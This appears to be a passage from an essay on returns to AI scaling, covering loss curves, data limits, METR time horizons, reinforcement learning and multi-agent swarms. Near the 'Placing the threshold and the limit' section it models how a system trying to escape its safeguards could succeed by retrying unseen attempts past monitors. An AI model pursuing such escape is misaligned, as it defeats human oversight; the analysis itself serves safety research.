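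Neither way of counting shows whether scaling is worth the money, because a unit of loss has no fixed value to a user. According to Ord, early believers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were enthusiastic because a big company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast. He adds that better algorithms do not make the curve steeper. An algorithm three times as efficient reaches any given loss with a third of the compute, but the next improvement still requires multiplying resources by the same factor.

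### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla experiments never used the same text twice, so D in the formula means fresh text. The DeepMind team projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. A developer who cannot find that much fresh text has to train on some text more than once.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran a large set of controlled experiments to find out what a second or tenth reading is worth, which they describe in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Earlier advice had been to avoid repetition. They found that it helps, but that each further pass adds less than the one before. Their formula replaces the number of tokens with an equivalent amount of fresh text, D′. If U is the amount of distinct text and the model goes over it E times (here E is the number of passes, not the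 loss floor), then

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R*))

R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the effective amount of data, D′, can never exceed (1 + R*) times the amount of unique data, U, however many times the model trains on the same text.

For example, if R* is 15 and a developer has 1 trillion tokens of distinct text, four passes over it are worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, nearly as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 trillion, forty about 14.9 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 trillion. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, an August 2026 essay by a practitioner, says developers usually make fewer than four passes, and only over selected high-quality text.

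A fixed supply of text in effect raises the loss floor. Suppose a developer has unlimited compute but only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. With a single pass through the data, the published constants imply that even an infinitely large model could not get its loss below 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. With unlimited repetition and the same R* of 15, the limit would be about 1.77. Both figures are too optimistic for very large models, which start to memorize the training text and stop improving at predicting new text. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed this overfitting when they enlarged a model without giving it more data.

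Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to natural text allowed about twice as much scaling as natural text alone. They still concluded that existing data limits how far scaling can go, and called for better ways of using it.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They compared training methods by estimating the loss each would approach as compute grew. One method was to train ever larger models with strong regularization, meaning techniques that discourage memorizing. The other was to average the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the text.

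The ensemble could beat a single model with the same total number of parameters and reach a lower loss in the limit. Developers can combine the two methods by training larger models and more of them. The lowest loss they can reach with scarce text therefore depends on the training method, and a developer with spare compute can reduce it. A practical drawback of ensembles is that every model has to run each time somebody uses one.

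The type of model may also matter. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* used the formula for repeated text to compare ordinary language models, which always predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage. The diffusion models did better when text was scarce. A shortage of text makes further gains harder to achieve, but these experiments do not show a level at which gains stop.

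### What the fitted curves leave out

DeepMind trained models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Its fitted curves correctly predicted that Chinchilla, which used nearly 200 times that budget, would beat Gopher. The largest runs today probably use more than 30,000 times that budget, which is a much longer projection.

Other tests show that a scaling formula can fit its data closely and still forecast poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large far outside the range of the runs used for the fit as inside it, even though in some cases it explained over 99% of the variation in the data. There is also no accepted theory of why error follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes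 the reason as unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on deep learning theory, advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, because the slope can change when the conditions do.

Even a perfect forecast would predict only loss on text like the training text. Lilian Weng's review *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* treats the laws as essentially a guide to dividing scarce compute between model size and data. Loss is a good measure for that purpose but a much poorer measure of skill. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that developers wanted a system that could write programs and prove theorems, not one that predicted random web pages, and used web text because they had it. At first, getting better at predicting web text also improves the wanted skills, since the web contains some mathematics and code. Later, much of the improvement is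 in predicting things like celebrity gossip and the style of obscure forums. A developer can get more of the wanted skills from the same compute by choosing better text, but the fitted curve no longer applies once the data changes.

The average loss can also change very little when a model's skill improves a lot. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a piece of reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right token there from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.001 × ln(90), or about 0.0045, which is about 4% of the 0.12 in the worked example. For the same reason, a loss close to the floor would not prove that a model's abilities had stopped growing.

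Loss is also a poor guide to behaviour. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples each from Chinchilla and Gopher and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. Chinchilla had clearly lower loss, but the average toxicity scores were almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

These formulas do not include the usefulness threshold or the manageability limit. Loss follows a power law, so the curve is as smooth where a system becomes able to do safety research, or to get past its monitors, as it is anywhere else. If the useful and manageable range began at Chinchilla's scale and spanned a hundredfold increase in compute, loss would fall by only about 0.1 across it. To find either end of the range, researchers have to test what models can do, and what their safeguards can stop, at known levels of compute.

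## From lower error to longer tasks: experiments and the record of released models

A fall of 0.1 in loss can leave a system about as useful as before, or enable it to do work that it used to fail at. The effect depends largely on how many steps the system must get right in a row. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. The chance of success is then e^(−10L), where L is the average loss on those tokens, so each fall of about 0.095 in L multiplies the success rate by 2.6. That would raise a weak model's success rate from 0.1% to 0.26%, which nobody would notice, but a stronger model's from 35% to 90%.

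### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers may get no warning.

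In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed sudden jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only when every digit is right. When the researchers rescored GPT-3 models' sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

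This explains the jumps but does not make them harmless. A sum with most of its digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer, and a break-in fails if its last step fails. A score that gives partial credit can show an ability developing before the jump, but only if someone measures it.

Scoring may not be the whole explanation either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

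To forecast a test score, developers often predict a model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss to a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. The second step often fails. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

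A model's loss can improve on a multiple-choice test without its score improving. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 10% to 35%. Its loss on the right answer improves, but it now picks the wrong one, because the score, unlike the loss, also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers.

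Calling any gain sudden or gradual raises a more basic difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such claims need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but the gap between their scores may bear little relation to the gap in their capability.

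### How accuracy per step becomes task length

The length of task a system can finish is at least a quantity that people care about. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how it depends on accuracy at each step. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its chance of an error never changes, and that one error ruins the task. It completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

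H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half:

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps the model completes half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times as long. When the accuracy p is close to 1, the feasible length H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model whose feasible length doubled every year, starting from a single step, would have yearly accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. On a chart of accuracy, this steady exponential growth would look like progress levelling off.

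Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress, and that spending more on compute may be worthwhile if a system's value depends on the length of the tasks it can complete. If the error rate falls as C^(−γ), where C is compute, task length rises as C^γ. Whether the extra compute is worth its cost still depends on γ and on how much more a long task is worth than a short one.

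### Models that err more after their own errors

To test whether real models behave as the formula predicts, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning.

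All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although four sizes per family were too few to fit a scaling law.

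Accuracy fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that a long text alone makes the task harder. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

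Scaling models past 200 billion parameters made them nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this. Removing earlier turns from the context helped. The clearest remedy was to use versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong.

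Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at a required success rate of 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. GPT-5 was therefore only about 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step, but it completed five times as many steps.

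The task Sinha and colleagues used, adding numbers, is very different from running a research project. They describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a plan can change and an agent can often notice and repair a mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord applied the same mathematics to realistic tasks, with minutes of human work in place of steps. He summarizes it in Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If H is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

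2^(−t/H)

H, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If H is two hours, the agent succeeds a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about 1/70 as long as H.

Ord has since accepted evidence against a constant failure rate. He finds Gus Hamilton's analysis of the same kind of data fairly convincing. Hamilton concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

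This can be true even though Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy get worse with every turn. Their agents repeated one kind of step, while realistic tasks differ from one another. An agent may fail early at tasks it does not understand, so the tasks still running after an hour are mostly ones it is good at. The failure rate across all the tasks then falls over time, even if the agent gets no more reliable on any of them.

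A common way to describe a changing rate is to raise t/H to a power k, so that success becomes 2^(−(t/H)^k). A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a smaller k gives a falling one. The horizons in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, fit a k of about 0.7. For a two-hour horizon, the two versions give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.7) |
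| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 3% | 10 hours | 20 hours |

With a falling rate, the agent is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed occasionally on very long ones. The value of 0.7 is only illustrative. The 99% horizon is the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. According to Ord, Hamilton's estimate of it differs by a factor of 20 from the one implied by the usual method, and the data are too weak to show which is more accurate.

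### METR's time horizons

The best-known record of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR argues for using length because agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single action. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to each agent's results to estimate its 50% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent would complete half the time.

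METR first found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. In January 2026 it revised its task set, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On the new tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The estimate depends on the starting date and the models included. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and later estimates are closer to four months. The post forecasts slower growth once RL takes up a sizable share of compute, because developers can then no longer increase RL compute so quickly.

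This growth is much faster than the fall in pretraining loss would predict. Epoch AI's best estimates are that compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, or roughly as effective compute to the power 0.53. The part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of only 0.15 to 0.18. If errors per step fell no faster than that, horizons would double about once a year. Even if software efficiency grows fiftyfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the exponent for horizons is still 0.38. So either errors on these tasks are falling faster than average prediction error, or much of the gain comes from RL, longer reasoning and better tools. Some of these make long tasks more expensive to run.

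METR's tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the expanded set was nearly saturated. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results largely determine the estimate.

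Task difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth probably came from crossing this 2-to-30-minute range, but the growth since then did not, as the best systems had passed two hours by the end of 2025.

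Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, and METR's own list of differences between the two supports his objection. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin also criticizes METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are strong objections to reading "16 hours" as two days of a typical employee's work, but they are weaker against the trend, because earlier models failed the same artificial tasks.

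In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the difference, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

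### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of skills by combining many benchmarks into one score. Different models are tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected result rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Hard new benchmarks can extend the scale after models have mastered the old ones.

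The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's own version has sped up more, to 1.9 times its earlier rate by METR's estimate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

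A rise of about five points on the index has accompanied each doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the recent trend in METR's own measurements. This agreement supports the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence, since both measures rely largely on tidy tasks with answers a computer can check.

Lewis's objection applies here. Ten points at the top of the index may not represent the same gain as ten points lower down, so a straight line does not show that returns are holding steady. The horizontal axis also shows time rather than compute, so the line could stay straight even if each point took more compute than the last.

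### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

On work that companies need done, AI agents succeed at much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared those trends with data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons he derived from the Epoch index were roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

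The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) come from sessions in which the company's researchers used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

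A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for work that agents did on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that from August to October they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

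Part of the gap between these figures and the benchmarks could come from whom METR timed. Its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as two hours on METR's scale could then count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Real requests are also sometimes vague or impossible, and an agent's tools can break, but Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these problems, so they can't explain the rest. Part of the rest is probably due to the lack of judgment that METR's open-ended tasks revealed.

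The 33-fold gap looks especially wide because it is measured at 80% success. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, an agent that succeeded at 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed at 21% of six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46) and reach 80% at about 50 minutes. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of the six-hour tasks and, by Naam's estimate, reached 80% at 16 minutes. Success in real work thus falls slowly with length, as in Hamilton's account. At 50% success the gap is much smaller, though still large. The agents' horizon was somewhere between two and three hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model that was by then half a year old.

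Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply. But OpenAI's agents improved more on longer tasks. In March they succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures neither confirm nor rule out a doubling every four months, which would have multiplied that length by 3.4. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

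OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may change what they delegate as the models improve, which weakens all these comparisons over time. The success rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder problems, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit an agent. Google published data for only one period, so its data can't provide a trend for comparison.

### Placing the threshold and the limit

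None of these scales marks the usefulness threshold. The systems of late 2026 were plainly above it for monitoring training runs, where they succeeded almost 80% of the time and a person can step in. They were still below it for designing the evaluations that safety research depends on, regardless of their time horizon.

The manageability limit is even harder to find this way. METR's tasks have no opponent and allow recovery from most mistakes, while a system trying to escape its safeguards would face monitors and might be caught at its first mistake. A long horizon on such tasks could therefore overstate the danger. It could also understate it, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. In the version of the half-life model with a falling failure rate, an agent completes about 3% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. Over 100 independent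 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96% in the first case and 9% in the second. Real attempts would not be independent, and good monitoring would end the series early.

This affects the width of the range, because work that nobody can easily check requires a system that almost never fails, so the threshold for such work depends on the 99% horizon. A dangerous act that the system can retry unseen may need only the 3% horizon. In the table above, a system with a 99% horizon of 17 seconds has a 3% horizon of 20 hours, so it could pass the limit long before anyone could trust it with work that is hard to check. Where people can check results and catch failed attacks, the advantage shifts back towards usefulness, because they can discard bad work and stop the system before it tries again.

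## Returns to reinforcement learning, longer thinking and many agents

Until about 2024, developers spent most of their additional compute on pretraining. Since then they have put much more into reinforcement learning, letting models think longer before they answer, and running many copies of a model on one problem. All three usually improve results, but each further gain tends to require multiplying the compute again, and in some cases results level off or get worse as compute increases.

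### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to study how the results of RL depend on compute. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. During training, they measured the model's pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

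The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. At C_mid it reaches 45%. With ten times as much compute it reaches 57.3%, and with a hundred times as much it reaches 59.7%, so the first tenfold increase adds about 12 points and the second only 2.4. If B is 2, the model reaches 59.7% after the first tenfold increase.

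When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, the forecast closely matched the results of the next 50,000.

Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, A. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and two newer formulas for turning rewards into parameter changes also raised it a lot. Longer chains of reasoning and larger batches (more attempts behind each update) slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Other changes affected only how quickly training approached the ceiling. For example, having some chips generate answers continuously while others updated the model left fewer chips idle, so training reached about the same ceiling sooner.

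The distinction between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed became less clear when the team combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of the altered recipes reached nearly the same ceiling but more slowly. Restoring the older reward formula, which had done much worse in the first comparison, lowered the speed (B) from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling (A). A low ceiling may therefore come from a fault that any of several fixes can remove, so it is weak evidence of a limit on RL itself.

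Each ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training problems. More RL of the same kind eventually stops raising the pass rate, but developers can still enlarge the model or write new problems. The curve does not measure how well the training carries over to other work. With small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

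*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, well beyond the compute of most runs, so most developers may never see it. Before the plateau, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well as the S-curve, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, so a forecast that holds for one doubling would cover only a small part of that increase.

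### How much ten times the RL is worth

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared RL with longer thinking, using OpenAI's charts for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was roughly half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 is consistent with this: accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

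Those increases added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. But a chart xAI released with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had become as large as pretraining compute. When the two are equal, increasing RL tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and increasing it a hundredfold multiplies the total by about 50. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the RL compute, which no one could afford.

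The millionfold figure is much less certain than the comparison of slopes. Ord combined the slopes with two older estimates, one from board games, that 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times the training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his argument but calls the RL data thin. His slopes also describe particular training runs, and Khatri and colleagues raised a performance ceiling by nine points by changing only the numerical precision. The best models have kept improving steadily since Ord wrote in November 2025, so if returns to RL are as poor as he thinks, developers have found gains elsewhere.

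Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, also offers a reason for RL to scale badly. He calculates that a model gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. In pretraining, every token shows the model how good its last prediction was. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before learning only whether the final answer was right. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the model nearly always fails. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt carries 0.08 bits on average, so the model learns slowly from the problems it finds hardest. Longer tasks make this worse, unless developers can reward partial progress.

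But much of what a model learns from web text is trivia, while the result of an RL attempt concerns a skill the developer wants the model to have. Ord himself notes that RL, unlike imitating text, has taken systems beyond human level before. His argument explains why RL needs so much compute but does not establish a limit on what RL can teach.

### Longer thinking and its price

Accuracy usually rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. Ord finds the same slope in o1, in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Using 100 times the tokens raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, or about nine points per doubling. Some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

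RL helps a model benefit from longer thinking. In Ord's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built from, RL gave only a modest gain at the same length of reasoning. Most of the improvement came from RL letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. In this first round of reasoning models, RL added about 1% to the cost of training, but the extra tokens made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

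Ord objects to the way companies chart these gains, with cost on a logarithmic axis. A model that scores higher but sits on the same line has only used more compute. A better model would reach the same accuracy at lower cost, which would put its line further to the left. By this test, he at first saw little improvement between o1 and o3, but he later found that o3 needed only about a third as many tokens as o1. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in minutes.

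More thinking can also lower accuracy. As a chain of reasoning grows, a model gets worse at separating relevant information from noise, a problem researchers call context rot. Sinha and colleagues saw a related decline over the many turns of their adding task.

A toy model shows how this can produce a plateau or a decline. Suppose that, with every additional thousand tokens, a language model has a 10% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 2% chance of spoiling a right one. As it thinks longer, its accuracy approaches 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. Longer thinking therefore helps a lot on hard problems, where accuracy starts at 20%, but makes results worse on easy ones, where it starts at 95%.

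The cost matters most for long tasks. In another essay in the series, Ord asks whether the cost of running AI agents has grown faster than the length of task they can do. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000 times larger and wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, so the computation per task grew about 400 million-fold. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task models can do, rose several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. To keep the cost per hour of human work level, the price of running one parameter on one token would have had to fall roughly 100,000-fold. Ord allows for huge efficiency gains, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the true figure may be smaller. But he thinks it plausible that the cost of METR's best results has also grown exponentially. If it has grown faster than the horizon, the best agents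 are becoming less cost-competitive with human workers, even as they manage longer tasks.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. This can be true even while the best results become more expensive. Suppose this year's best result costs $1,000 per task and the cost of matching it falls tenfold a year. Matching it will cost $100 next year, even if next year's best result costs $3,000. Someone who needs only a fixed level of capability has to wait a year or two for the price to fall, while someone who always wants the best result keeps paying more.

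Developers can also shift some computation from running a model to training it. They let a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. This would work best where answers are easy to check. Ord thinks the effects could range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to make better ones.

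### Many agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their combined running time was about 100 years. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) suggests that such swarms may be a new way to turn compute into better results. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other.

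Naam is more sceptical in an October 2026 review of the evidence. He finds that adding agents speeds up work a lot, because they can work on separate problems at once, but helps much less with solving harder problems. In the best evidence he has on larger teams, the gain grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents, and it may level off. He admits that the experiments are imperfect and too few.

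Forecasts of AI-driven research often assume far better returns. In one model that Naam discusses, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In another, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6. Going from one agent to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, which would multiply the number of papers by about 1,000 in the first model and the rate of software progress by about 14,000 in the second. If output instead grew as the number of agents to the power 0.1, the same increase in agents would only double it.

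How fast the gains from adding agents fade depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem and a reliable checker picks out the solution, 100 agents succeed 63% of the time, and 460 succeed 99% of the time. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, and if none of them can find the necessary idea, adding copies doesn't help. Without a checker, the agents may have to vote. If 30% of them favour the right answer and 40% favour the same wrong one, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

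Experiments at equal compute suggest that much of a team's advantage comes from using more tokens. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on multi-step reasoning problems. A single agent nearly always matched or beat a team given the same compute. Teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, and gained more when the underlying model was weak. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose swarms and individual agents found about the same number of software vulnerabilities per token.

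Whether more agents help also depends on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports 180 experiments that varied how agents worked together but kept the total number of tokens the same. On financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and market data separately, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent, because each action changed what the later ones had to work with. When a single agent already succeeded at least about 45% of the time, adding more helped little or hurt.

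Teams can also become too large to agree. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard showed each agent part of a national flag and let the group discuss which country it belonged to. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members reinforced one another's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that groups of different models did better than groups of copies of one model.

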